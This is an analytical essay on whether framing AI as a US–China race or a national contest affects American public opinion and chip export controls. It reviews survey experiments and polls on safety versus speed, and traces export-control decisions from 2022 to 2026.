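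The 27 per cent figure is easy to misread, since the share of people who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 per cent. GovAI doesn't explain what the figure is a percentage of, but it can be reproduced by comparing average scores from the published answers. (Zhang and Dafoe gave everyone who answered "don't know" the overall average.) The average was about 0.61 in the control group and just under 0.45 in the war-risk group, which is 27 per cent lower. But the percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would average about 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 per cent.

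The war-risk message shifted opinion by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small but not negligible effect. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Strong agreement fell from 23 to 18 per cent, and disagreement rose from 14 to 20 per cent.

There are also reasons to doubt this effect. The war-risk and common-humanity messages contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, so if that warning had changed people's minds, both should have worked. Maybe Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's more hopeful ending offset the warning. The effect could also be due to chance, because Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, and six comparisons that each carry a 5 per cent risk of a false positive have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one.

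Perhaps the most interesting result is that whether people wanted more military AI did little to predict whether they wanted to cooperate with China. The correlation between responses to the two statements was only −0.05, on a scale where −1 would mean that enthusiasm for one policy always went with opposition to the other. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who had read the war-risk message. Zhang and Dafoe take this as a sign that the message led people to see the policies as alternatives, but −0.12 is still very weak, and chance could explain the difference from the control group's −0.06.

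Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, which would hide some of the opposition between the two policies. Even so, judging by these answers, the public doesn't seem to think that every gain for China is a loss for America.

For our purposes, the experiment's main weakness is that the control group also read about an arms race. The statement about military AI also mentions falling behind China. So the experiment shows whether a nationalist message adds anything once people are already thinking about a race, but it can't show what they would have thought if nobody had mentioned one. The race frame could have a similar, large effect on all four groups.

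The messages also differed in content, because only the nationalist group learned of a leaked memo about China's progress. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, by contrast, everyone got the same facts in different words. If the nationalist group had become more hawkish, we couldn't have told whether the frame or the memo was responsible. None of the texts presented a particular company or model as its country's champion, although the proposed partnerships with American tech companies come close.

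### What a null result is worth

Failing to find an effect means little unless the experiment was big enough to find one. Suppose researchers compare two groups of *n* people each and accept the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The smallest effect that they will detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the margin by which the true effect must exceed that threshold to be found 80 per cent of the time.

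The formula gives 0.18 standard deviations with 500 people per group, roughly the size of Zhang and Dafoe's groups, and 0.89 with 20 people per group. On the agreement scale they used, 0.89 standard deviations would be about one full step, such as from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree". It would be remarkable if a short text moved the average answer that far.

The null result for the nationalist message is fairly informative, because the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimate points slightly the other way, so the message is unlikely to have increased support for military AI by more than about 0.1 standard deviations. The war-risk effect of 0.15 is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. If the true effect is that size, an exact repetition would miss it about one time in three, and detecting it four times out of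 five would require about 700 people per group.

We can learn much less from two small experiments posted on an online forum in 2026. In one, 39 Americans answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the other, 40 Americans imagined being president and decided whether to order a pre-emptive strike on China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise produced a statistically significant change in attitudes towards international cooperation on AI. But with about 20 people per group, an effect as large as that of the war-risk message would be statistically significant only about 8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if there were no effect at all.

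The participants also had little room to become more cooperative. On average, they rated the claim that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race at between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7. Samples this small can still reveal very large differences, such as the one between the 90 per cent of conservatives and the 20 per cent of liberals who authorised the strike. However, the experimenter found no significant difference between the two groups' attitudes to cooperation.

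### Analogies from trade with China

Larger studies have looked at how Americans think about trade with China. They offer only an analogy to AI, because people have argued for decades about how trade affects prices and jobs, while most have thought much less about AI policy. But they test two ideas that often accompany the national-champion image, namely that China's rise is America's loss and that economic relations are a matter of national security.

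Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, report parallel experiments in the United States and China from the winter of 2020–21. Participants read that their country was rising or declining economically relative to a trading partner, and then said whether they supported a trade agreement with it. When Americans read that their country was declining relative to an unnamed partner, support fell by 43 per cent compared with the control group. When the partner was China, it fell by 86 per cent. (Like the 27 per cent above, these are relative falls, so they don't mean that 86 in 100 people changed their minds.)

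Support also fell in China, by 28 per cent, when the partner was named as the United States, even though participants read that China was the one rising. The American results held among Democrats, although the effect was considerably stronger among Republicans and independents. These results are the best evidence that talk of losing ground to China can make Americans less willing to cooperate with it. The nationalist message about AI may have had so little effect because everyone in that experiment, including the control group, had already read about China as a rival.

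A second study suggests that fear can have the opposite effect. *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists* (Bulman 2022) examines American opinion on the tariffs that the Trump administration began imposing in 2018. People who feared a conflict with China, or thought that a new cold war had begun, were more likely to have turned against the tariffs. Bulman's explanation is that they saw trade as a way to prevent a war. This finding is only a correlation, because he didn't assign these fears at random. He did randomly assign a short text arguing that trade reduces the risk of conflict. It made readers less supportive of the trade war overall, but it had no effect on those who were already worried about security, perhaps because they already believed the argument.

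The two studies are compatible if "losing to China" and "going to war with China" are different messages. The message about losing seems to make people less cooperative, while the one about war may make them more cautious, which would fit its small effect on support for military AI. Politicians who talk about an AI arms race tend to send both messages at once, so the overall effect on their listeners is hard to predict.

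### Emails to state legislators

Legislators shape policy more directly than voters do, and they may react differently from members of a survey panel. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe a rare experiment on politicians. Daniel Schiff also did the count of congressional tweets. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six messages, chosen at random.

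Each message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. The messages also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar about AI.

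According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff's paper on the experiment, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent compared with the background message, and expert information increased it by 28 per cent. These increases are also relative, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the background message, between 13 and 14 would have responded to a story. Legislators engaged as much with the ethics emails as with the competition emails, and Schiff and Schiff say this was true regardless of party.

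In 2021, emails about competition with China were effective at getting state legislators' attention, but no more effective than emails about a wrongful arrest. That counts against the idea that politicians find the national contest uniquely gripping. Because the emails went to real offices, with about 1,200 in each group, the result is stronger evidence about attention than any survey of the public.

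The experiment is much weaker evidence on policy. A legislator might click on a story about China because she doubts it, or an aide might click for her. State legislators also have no say over export controls or treaties, so rivalry with China may interest them less than it does members of Congress. And the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had settled opinions about AI that a message would have to compete with.

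### The closest tests since

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare people who read about AI as a national contest with people who read about AI with no mention of a rival. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two groups would read the same facts about a new American model, but one would see it described as a commercial product and the other as America's answer to China. With 700 people in each group, the experiment could detect an effect as small as the one the war-risk message had. Adding a third group that also read a rebuttal would show whether the effect persists despite it.

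For now, the nearest substitute is a poll that asked the same question twice. America's New Majority Project asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it, and 66 per cent chose limits while 19 per cent chose rapid development. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for rapid development rose to 33 per cent, and support for limits fell to 50 per cent.

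This suggests that mentioning China moves some people, and by more than anything in the arms-race experiment did. But the pollster didn't assign the reminder at random, and people who get the same question twice, with an argument in between, may well guess which answer the pollster wants. Even after hearing the argument for speed and none against it, people still preferred limits by a wide margin.

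In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked American voters whether they agreed with statements by several public figures, without naming the speakers. The statement closest to the national-champion image came from the White House adviser David Sacks, who said that the United States must do everything it can "to help our companies win" and get rid of red tape. About 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed. Far more, 60 per cent, agreed with Pope Leo's appeal to AI developers to cultivate moral discernment.

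The quotations differ in too many ways to test the frame. Sacks combined national success with deregulation and more construction, and a voter might like one and dislike another, whereas it is hard to object to moral discernment. In the same survey, Toscano and Stone ran an experiment that randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI. Voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. But the positions concerned liability, state laws and power plants, and none came with a mention of China. Toscano and Stone's organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws.

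*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, likewise tested people's preferences among different kinds of AI rules without testing the race frame. It also found, as background, that average support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. If the race frame makes people impatient with rules, it hasn't made the public in the two main competitors, China and the United States, less keen on them than people elsewhere.

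### Polls with and without a price

Polls can show whether voters are demanding that their government win the AI race, but not what causes their opinions. The results depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions a trade-off.

Most Americans favour US leadership in AI when the question mentions no cost. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of respondents rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found similar support, with 43 per cent calling American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent calling it somewhat important, or 77 per cent in all. The 43 per cent figure is much lower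 than RAND's 72 per cent mainly because it leaves out people who answered "somewhat important".

Neither question let respondents reject the idea of a race. The American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), a poll for a conservative think tank, included the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter of registered voters chose it, and 50 per cent called winning the race very or somewhat important. (The summary gives 54 per cent, but the chart and the main text give 50.) Democrats and the youngest voters were more likely to say that AI is not a race than that winning it is very important.

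Support for winning shrinks further when it competes with safety:

| Poll | What respondents weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% little or none |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Importance of winning, or "not a race" | 50% very or somewhat, 25% not a race |
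| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or speed with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if the lead might go to China | Majority for stricter rules |

The Gallup result comes from Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and the Fox News result from Balara (2025). The Change Research question is the most direct test, because it describes the sacrifice that opponents of regulation warn about. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them even on those terms. Yet in the company's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead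 and slow China down. Voters evidently want both safety and an American lead, but most pick safety when a pollster makes them choose.

Several of these pollsters' clients have a stake in the results. A coalition of artists' organisations that want protection from AI companies commissioned the survey described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). But polls by Gallup and Fox News also found a preference for safety, so campaigners probably didn't create it through their choice of wording.

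The size of the majority is less certain, because "careful approach" is an attractive phrase and few people will say they oppose it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, shows how much support can depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent of likely voters wanted to ban local data centres. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included safety requirements. Across eight questions about federal oversight of AI, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on the wording.

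Americans' beliefs about who is ahead make the trade-off harder to interpret. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although American government tests from that spring put the best American models about eight months ahead. The misperception predates DeepSeek. In 2018 GovAI asked half its sample to rate American AI research and the other half Chinese research, and the Chinese ratings were slightly higher. Someone who thinks China is already winning may feel that America has no lead to lose through stricter rules, or may feel that the country has to hurry. The polls don't show which reaction is more common.

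Chip exports are the one part of the rivalry where a majority clearly supports a tough policy. In American Compass' poll, 58 per cent of voters wanted to prohibit all sales of AI chips to China, and another 33 per cent would sell only the less advanced ones. But voters also wanted President Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China rather than further separation, by 66 to 12 per cent. Similarly, people in the 2018 experiment had seen no conflict between arming and cooperating.

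The pollsters also asked everyone who favoured some restriction to pick the best argument for it. Only about 17 per cent chose the argument that America is in a race and hurts itself by selling anything to China, even though everyone asked had just read a version of it. The first chip question had described a ban as a way to keep "the biggest possible lead over China". Among those who wanted a total ban, 44 per cent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government. People aren't always good at explaining their own opinions, so these answers may not reflect their actual reasons.

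## Judging its effect on chip export controls

Voters may favour a tough line on chips, but a small number of officials wrote the export rules. Between October 2022 and November 2026 they restricted sales of AI chips to China, relaxed some of the restrictions and then tightened them again. Researchers cannot rerun the October 2022 decision with officials who had never heard of an AI race, so they usually use process tracing instead. They take a single decision, list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left in memos, dates and the wording of the rule, and then look for that evidence.

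### How to trace a decision

Five explanations are worth testing on the chip rules:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The frame | Officials talk of an AI contest before they decide, and colleagues with the same facts but a different picture want something else | The talk appears only in public statements afterwards |
| Military facts | Rules follow intelligence about China's forces | Rules change while the intelligence stays the same |
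| Company interests | Companies lobby for the measure and gain from it | The companies with most at stake lose |
| Officials' prior beliefs | The same people wanted the same measure years earlier | They change position when the argument changes |
| Trade bargaining | Rules move with the trade talks, and officials get something in return | The government acts with nothing on offer |

An explanation can pass some of these tests without becoming much more likely. If the frame shaped a rule, officials must have used it before they decided. But people in Washington talked about an AI race throughout this period, so finding that officials used the frame beforehand only means we can't rule the explanation out. The most valuable evidence is what we would expect to see under only one explanation. An example would be notes from a meeting where an official opposed a restriction, heard that China was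 about to win the AI race, and changed her mind.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should move us. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that the frame mattered to a decision. We then find an internal memo that recommends the measure in order to win the AI race. We judge that such a memo had a 0.6 chance of existing if the frame mattered and a 0.3 chance if it didn't. Our new confidence is

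(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67%

In a hypothetical set of 100 such decisions, the frame mattered in 50, and 30 of those produced a memo. Of the 50 where it didn't matter, 15 also produced a memo. The frame therefore mattered in 30 of the 45 decisions with a memo, or two-thirds.

Only the ratio between the two chances affects the result. A minister would almost certainly give a speech about beating China either way, because a minister who chose the policy for other reasons would still defend it with a popular argument. The speech would therefore leave our estimate at about 50 per cent.

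Nobody knows the probabilities for any of the chip decisions, and I would distrust anyone who offered them. The calculation is still a useful habit, because doing it means asking how surprising a piece of evidence would be if our favourite explanation were wrong. More than one explanation can also be true. An official may believe in the race, be alarmed by an intelligence report and want a better trade deal.

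### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The main rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. BIS released the first big rule on 7 October 2022. According to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision published a year later, the original rule covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips, with additional limits on supplying Chinese supercomputers.

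The restriction on exporting model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, first appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which "adds a new control" on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Some accounts wrongly attribute this restriction to the 2022 rule. In 2022 officials were controlling hardware, and nobody had yet used export law to keep an AI model itself from a rival.

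Nvidia kept redesigning its chips to fit the rules. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast processing with fast data transfer between chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. The 2023 revision dropped the connection test and based the limits on processing power instead. Nvidia then built the H20, which has a much weaker processor but plenty of fast memory.

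The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to its guidance of 31 May 2026, exporters had needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to supply companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer was in another country (BIS, 2026). In January 2025 BIS moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide system called the AI Diffusion Rule.

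In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the rule's effective date as 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and the date when most companies had to comply as 15 May. In practice, companies therefore never had to follow the control on model weights, although it stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The announcement also left people unsure about the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries, which was now part of the unenforced rule.

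The administration reversed its policy on the H20 within three months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that the chip could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

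On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 on the government's measure of processing performance. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. The conditions are strict on paper. Nvidia may send China no more than half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers, the sales must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve Americans, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

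In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to the overseas data centres from which Chinese companies rent American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Networked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between them.

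The same rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying American-owned operations. It also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The trend and its unevenness may well have different causes.

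### October 2022: how an argument reached the White House

In 2021, the national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt and Robert Work advised Congress to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. It also recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the critical chipmaking machines, to keep those machines from China. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission and the founder of CSET, joined the Biden White House that year, as did Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's work on chips, went to the National Security Council.

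This is a short path from a report to a rule, and the officials involved evidently held their views before they took office. But the policy changed along the way. In a 2020 Brookings paper, *Maintaining China's dependence on democracies for advanced computer chips*, Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed withholding chipmaking machines so that China would have to keep buying its best chips from the United States and its allies, with narrower limits on chips for particular uses and users. The 2022 rule withheld both the machines and the best chips. Three years later, people who wanted to sell chips to China made Khan's earlier argument for keeping it dependent.

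The officials gave mainly military reasons in public. BIS said in October 2022 that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions and carry out human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a reference to Beijing's 2017 plan.

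The military reasons had a factual basis. In June 2022 CSET researchers reported finding 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. The buyers often went through intermediaries. Even an official with no view on who was winning at AI could reasonably conclude from this that banning sales to military buyers wasn't working and that only a ban on sales to the whole country would.

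The best evidence for the frame comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. He spoke on 16 September 2022 at a summit held by an organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal goes well beyond keeping particular weapons out of Chinese hands, because the largest possible lead would be worth having even if the Chinese army never bought a chip.

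The dates weaken this evidence, though. The government told Nvidia on 26 August that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China, three weeks before Sullivan's speech, so the speech can't have caused that decision. The speech may reflect what he already thought, or his staff may have written it to explain a policy that had already been decided. The internal papers that could settle the question are not public.

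Two of the rival explanations, company interests and trade bargaining, can't account for the rule. Nvidia stood to lose around $400 million of sales in a single quarter from the August restriction alone, and the administration didn't offer to lift the controls in exchange for anything.

The remaining explanations are military facts, prior beliefs and the frame, and the last two are hard to distinguish. Someone who has believed since 2019 that the United States is in a technological contest with China holds a prior belief with the same content as the frame. We would want to find an official who saw the same intelligence, didn't think in terms of a contest and proposed something milder. I know of no published account of such a person inside the Biden White House.

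I think the idea of a race between states probably influenced the 2022 rule, mostly through the people Biden appointed, but the narrower national-champion frame probably didn't. The rule dealt with chips and supercomputers, ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and nobody needed to think of an American AI company as the country's representative to write the rule.

### Deny the chips or sell them

By 2025 nearly everyone in the debate over chip export controls said that America had to win the AI race. They disagreed about whether winning meant keeping Nvidia's chips away from China or selling them to China.

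Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for denying chips to China in a January 2025 essay, just after DeepSeek released R1. Many people had taken DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that chips mattered less than they had thought. Amodei replied that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on training a better model, so they want as many chips as before. He expected that systems smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many. If the controls succeeded, he thought, the United States and its allies might take a commanding and long-lasting lead.

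Nvidia's case for selling chips to China started from the same wish. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios report on the administration's internal dispute, credits Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang with largely persuading Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is good for national security. On this view, if China can buy from Nvidia, it has less reason to develop alternatives and stays dependent on the United States. David Sacks warned that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the profits to compete with American chips everywhere else. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

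Part of the disagreement is about how soon AI will have its main effects. If decisive AI is two or three years away, the number of chips each side has now matters far more than Huawei's position in 2035. If AI will instead spread slowly through the economy for decades, a few months of extra training in China may harm the United States less than losing the world's developers to a Chinese supplier. Amodei expects powerful systems soon, so it is fairly natural for him to favor denying China chips. Sacks defined winning by the American share of the world's users, and by that measure losing customers is a setback.

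The other part is a factual question about China, and the evidence from 2025 weakens the case for selling. Soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Permitting sales won't keep China dependent if its government turns away legal chips to protect its own chipmakers. But Chinese AI companies still wanted the hardware. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Each side in Washington therefore has evidence to cite, since the companies were dependent on Nvidia's chips while their government was trying to end that dependence.

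The same frame supported both restricting the H20 in April 2025 and permitting it in July. Talk of beating China was as prominent in July as it had been in April, so it can't by itself explain the reversal. To explain it through process tracing, we need to find something that did change in those three months.

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June, with Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets high on the agenda. When the decision to lift the H20 restriction came out, Lutnick told reporters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a negotiating chip. These statements are much better evidence of motive than another speech about American leadership, because politicians who want to look tough on China have little reason to say they traded away a national-security restriction unless they did.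 Huang had also met Trump a few days before the decision, which fits the company-interest explanation, and I don't see how to tell from outside whether the trade talks or the company's interests counted for more.

The diffusion rule followed a similar pattern. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in January 2025 that America led the world in AI and had to keep it that way. In May her successors said they would not enforce the rule because it would have stifled American innovation and offended friendly countries. Both administrations wanted America to stay ahead, but in between, companies and allied governments had protested and a president with different supporters had taken office. Industry objections prevailed again in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The Commerce Department proposed a tiered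 licensing plan for chips and withdrew it little more than a week later because American AI companies objected.

The frame could still matter by setting the goal of policy without fixing the means. If so, the terms of a deal should reflect that goal even when other motives produced the deal, and some terms of the H200 rule do. A government that only wanted its 25 per cent would have no reason to cap sales at half the American volume, since the cap also limits what it collects. The cap and the protection for American customers make sense for a government that is willing to allow sales but wants the United States to stay ahead. In his announcement, Trump promised to "keep America's lead in AI". The administration may also have added the conditions to calm critics in Congress, but it would then still have been responding to people who cared about the lead.

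The frame also affects which arguments people make. Nvidia argued that selling chips to China would weaken China's chip industry, although it could have said that it wanted the revenue or that Chinese hospitals would benefit from better computers. When every proposal has to look like a way of beating China, some are never made, much as Entman observed of the options that American elites left out before the Gulf War. This influence is real but very hard to trace, because it leaves no written record.

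### November 2026: the race or the scandal?

The tightening of November 2026 has an obvious rival explanation, because it came days after Huang resigned. He had admitted to an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and Caputo and Curi report that American intelligence suspected the executive of being a Chinese agent. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

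Signs of the rule appeared before the scandal, which suggests that the scandal did not cause it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August that officials were preparing the rule, and Tom's Hardware relayed on 28 August that trade groups might see a draft in September. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, adds that Representative Michael Lawler had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025 and that the House had passed it, so the idea was at least a year old when Huang resigned.

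August isn't quite a clean "before" period, because a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship with the executive had reached Trump and other senior officials in May, six months before the public heard of the scandal. Trump also first approved action against suspected diversion in May. But some of the pressure to act came before the memo. *Scoop*, a companion report (Curi and Caputo, 2026), says that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act on Megaspeed since autumn 2025, and the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating the company since 2024.

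The scandal explains the timing much better. According to Caputo and Curi's six sources, Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November, and Lutnick held it up each time. By 5 November the scandal was already shaking the administration, and the rule appeared 11 days later. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published between those two dates, noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Reuters also described the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down.

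The rule's content still suggests that it came from the older draft. As far as the reports show, Trump had approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips, and officials had mainly been asking why Megaspeed wasn't on the government's blacklist. If the department had only wanted to calm the scandal, it could have just added Megaspeed to the list. Instead, it issued a worldwide licensing system with numerical thresholds, which is hard to write in 11 days.

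#### What the officials argued about

Caputo and Curi's account of 5 November is the closest we have to a record of the argument. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, went to the Oval Office with Lutnick. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who sided with the four against Lutnick. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. The others replied that China was already waging one against the United States. Trump told them to get it done.

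The disagreement in this account was over how Beijing would react and whether that mattered, and nobody mentions winning the AI race. Trump later described the disagreement the same way. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites CNN's reporting that he said one of his two secretaries "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up". He defended Lutnick's delay by saying that relations with China were very good.

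I put only a little weight on the sources' silence. The account is a few lines long, the meeting was about smuggling, and people who all believe they are in a race don't need to tell one another so. But if the frame had persuaded Trump, I would expect at least one of six talkative sources to mention it.

The sources have their own motives, too. Most of what they said makes Lutnick look bad, and he and Bessent had been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that the two men had any such confrontation. One official document supports the leakers on the main point. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, though departments don't normally credit their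 own rules to others.

Trade bargaining explains the delay well but the rule itself less convincingly. Fear of upsetting Beijing apparently held the measure back for months, and then the administration issued it on the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. Reuters observes that Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings, so the rule could have been leverage. But if trade bargaining can explain both waiting to protect relations and acting just before a summit, neither really tests the explanation. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry vowed countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule.

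#### Where the frame does appear

The frame appeared immediately in reactions to the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He would probably have said this whatever had led to the rule. BIS called the United States the global leader in AI and promised to promote the technology's use around the world, but the same language could equally introduce a rule allowing chip sales.

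One exemption counts against the idea that officials treated every Chinese gain as an American loss. The rule exempts computing for online retailers and social media companies, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. Officials who wanted to hurt Chinese technology companies in general would not have exempted them, because Chinese retailers and video apps are formidable competitors of American ones.

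The clearest national-champion language in the episode was about Huang. The day before Nvidia's board voted to reinstate him on 23 November, Trump wrote that his return would be the best thing for the company and for the country. Afterwards he called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. He wanted Nvidia to continue investigating its own compliance with export controls, and spoke of its "Patriotic Duty to protect U.S. National Security". *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Huang was facing questions in Congress about the controls by 1 December.

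Within about a week, the same president presided over new limits on where Nvidia could sell and praised its chief executive as a national asset. Seeing Nvidia as a champion may have helped Huang get his job back, but it didn't stop the government from restricting the company's customers. Worries about Chinese access to American computing had produced the draft rule, and the scandal very probably brought it forward. There is little sign that Nvidia's image as a champion changed the draft or its timing.

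The ratings in the last column are my judgements of how well the evidence shows that the frame changed each decision. A weak rating means that the evidence is thin, not that the frame had no effect.

| Decision | Frame invoked | Main rival cause | Evidence that the frame mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | A race between states, with the largest possible lead | Chinese military use; officials' earlier beliefs | Moderate for the race frame, weak for the national-champion frame |
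| January 2025: worldwide licensing and a control on model weights | Keeping America's lead | Chinese access through other countries; officials' earlier beliefs | Weak to moderate |
| April 2025: licence needed for the H20 | Little in the stated reason | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | Weak |
| May 2025: diffusion rule no longer enforced | Protecting American innovation | Protests from companies and allies | Weak |
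| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology | Trade bargaining over rare earths; Nvidia's lobbying | Weak, and strong for trade bargaining |
| December 2025: opening to the H200 | Keeping America's lead while selling | Nvidia's lobbying; the 25 per cent payment | Weak for the decision to sell, moderate for the limits on sales |
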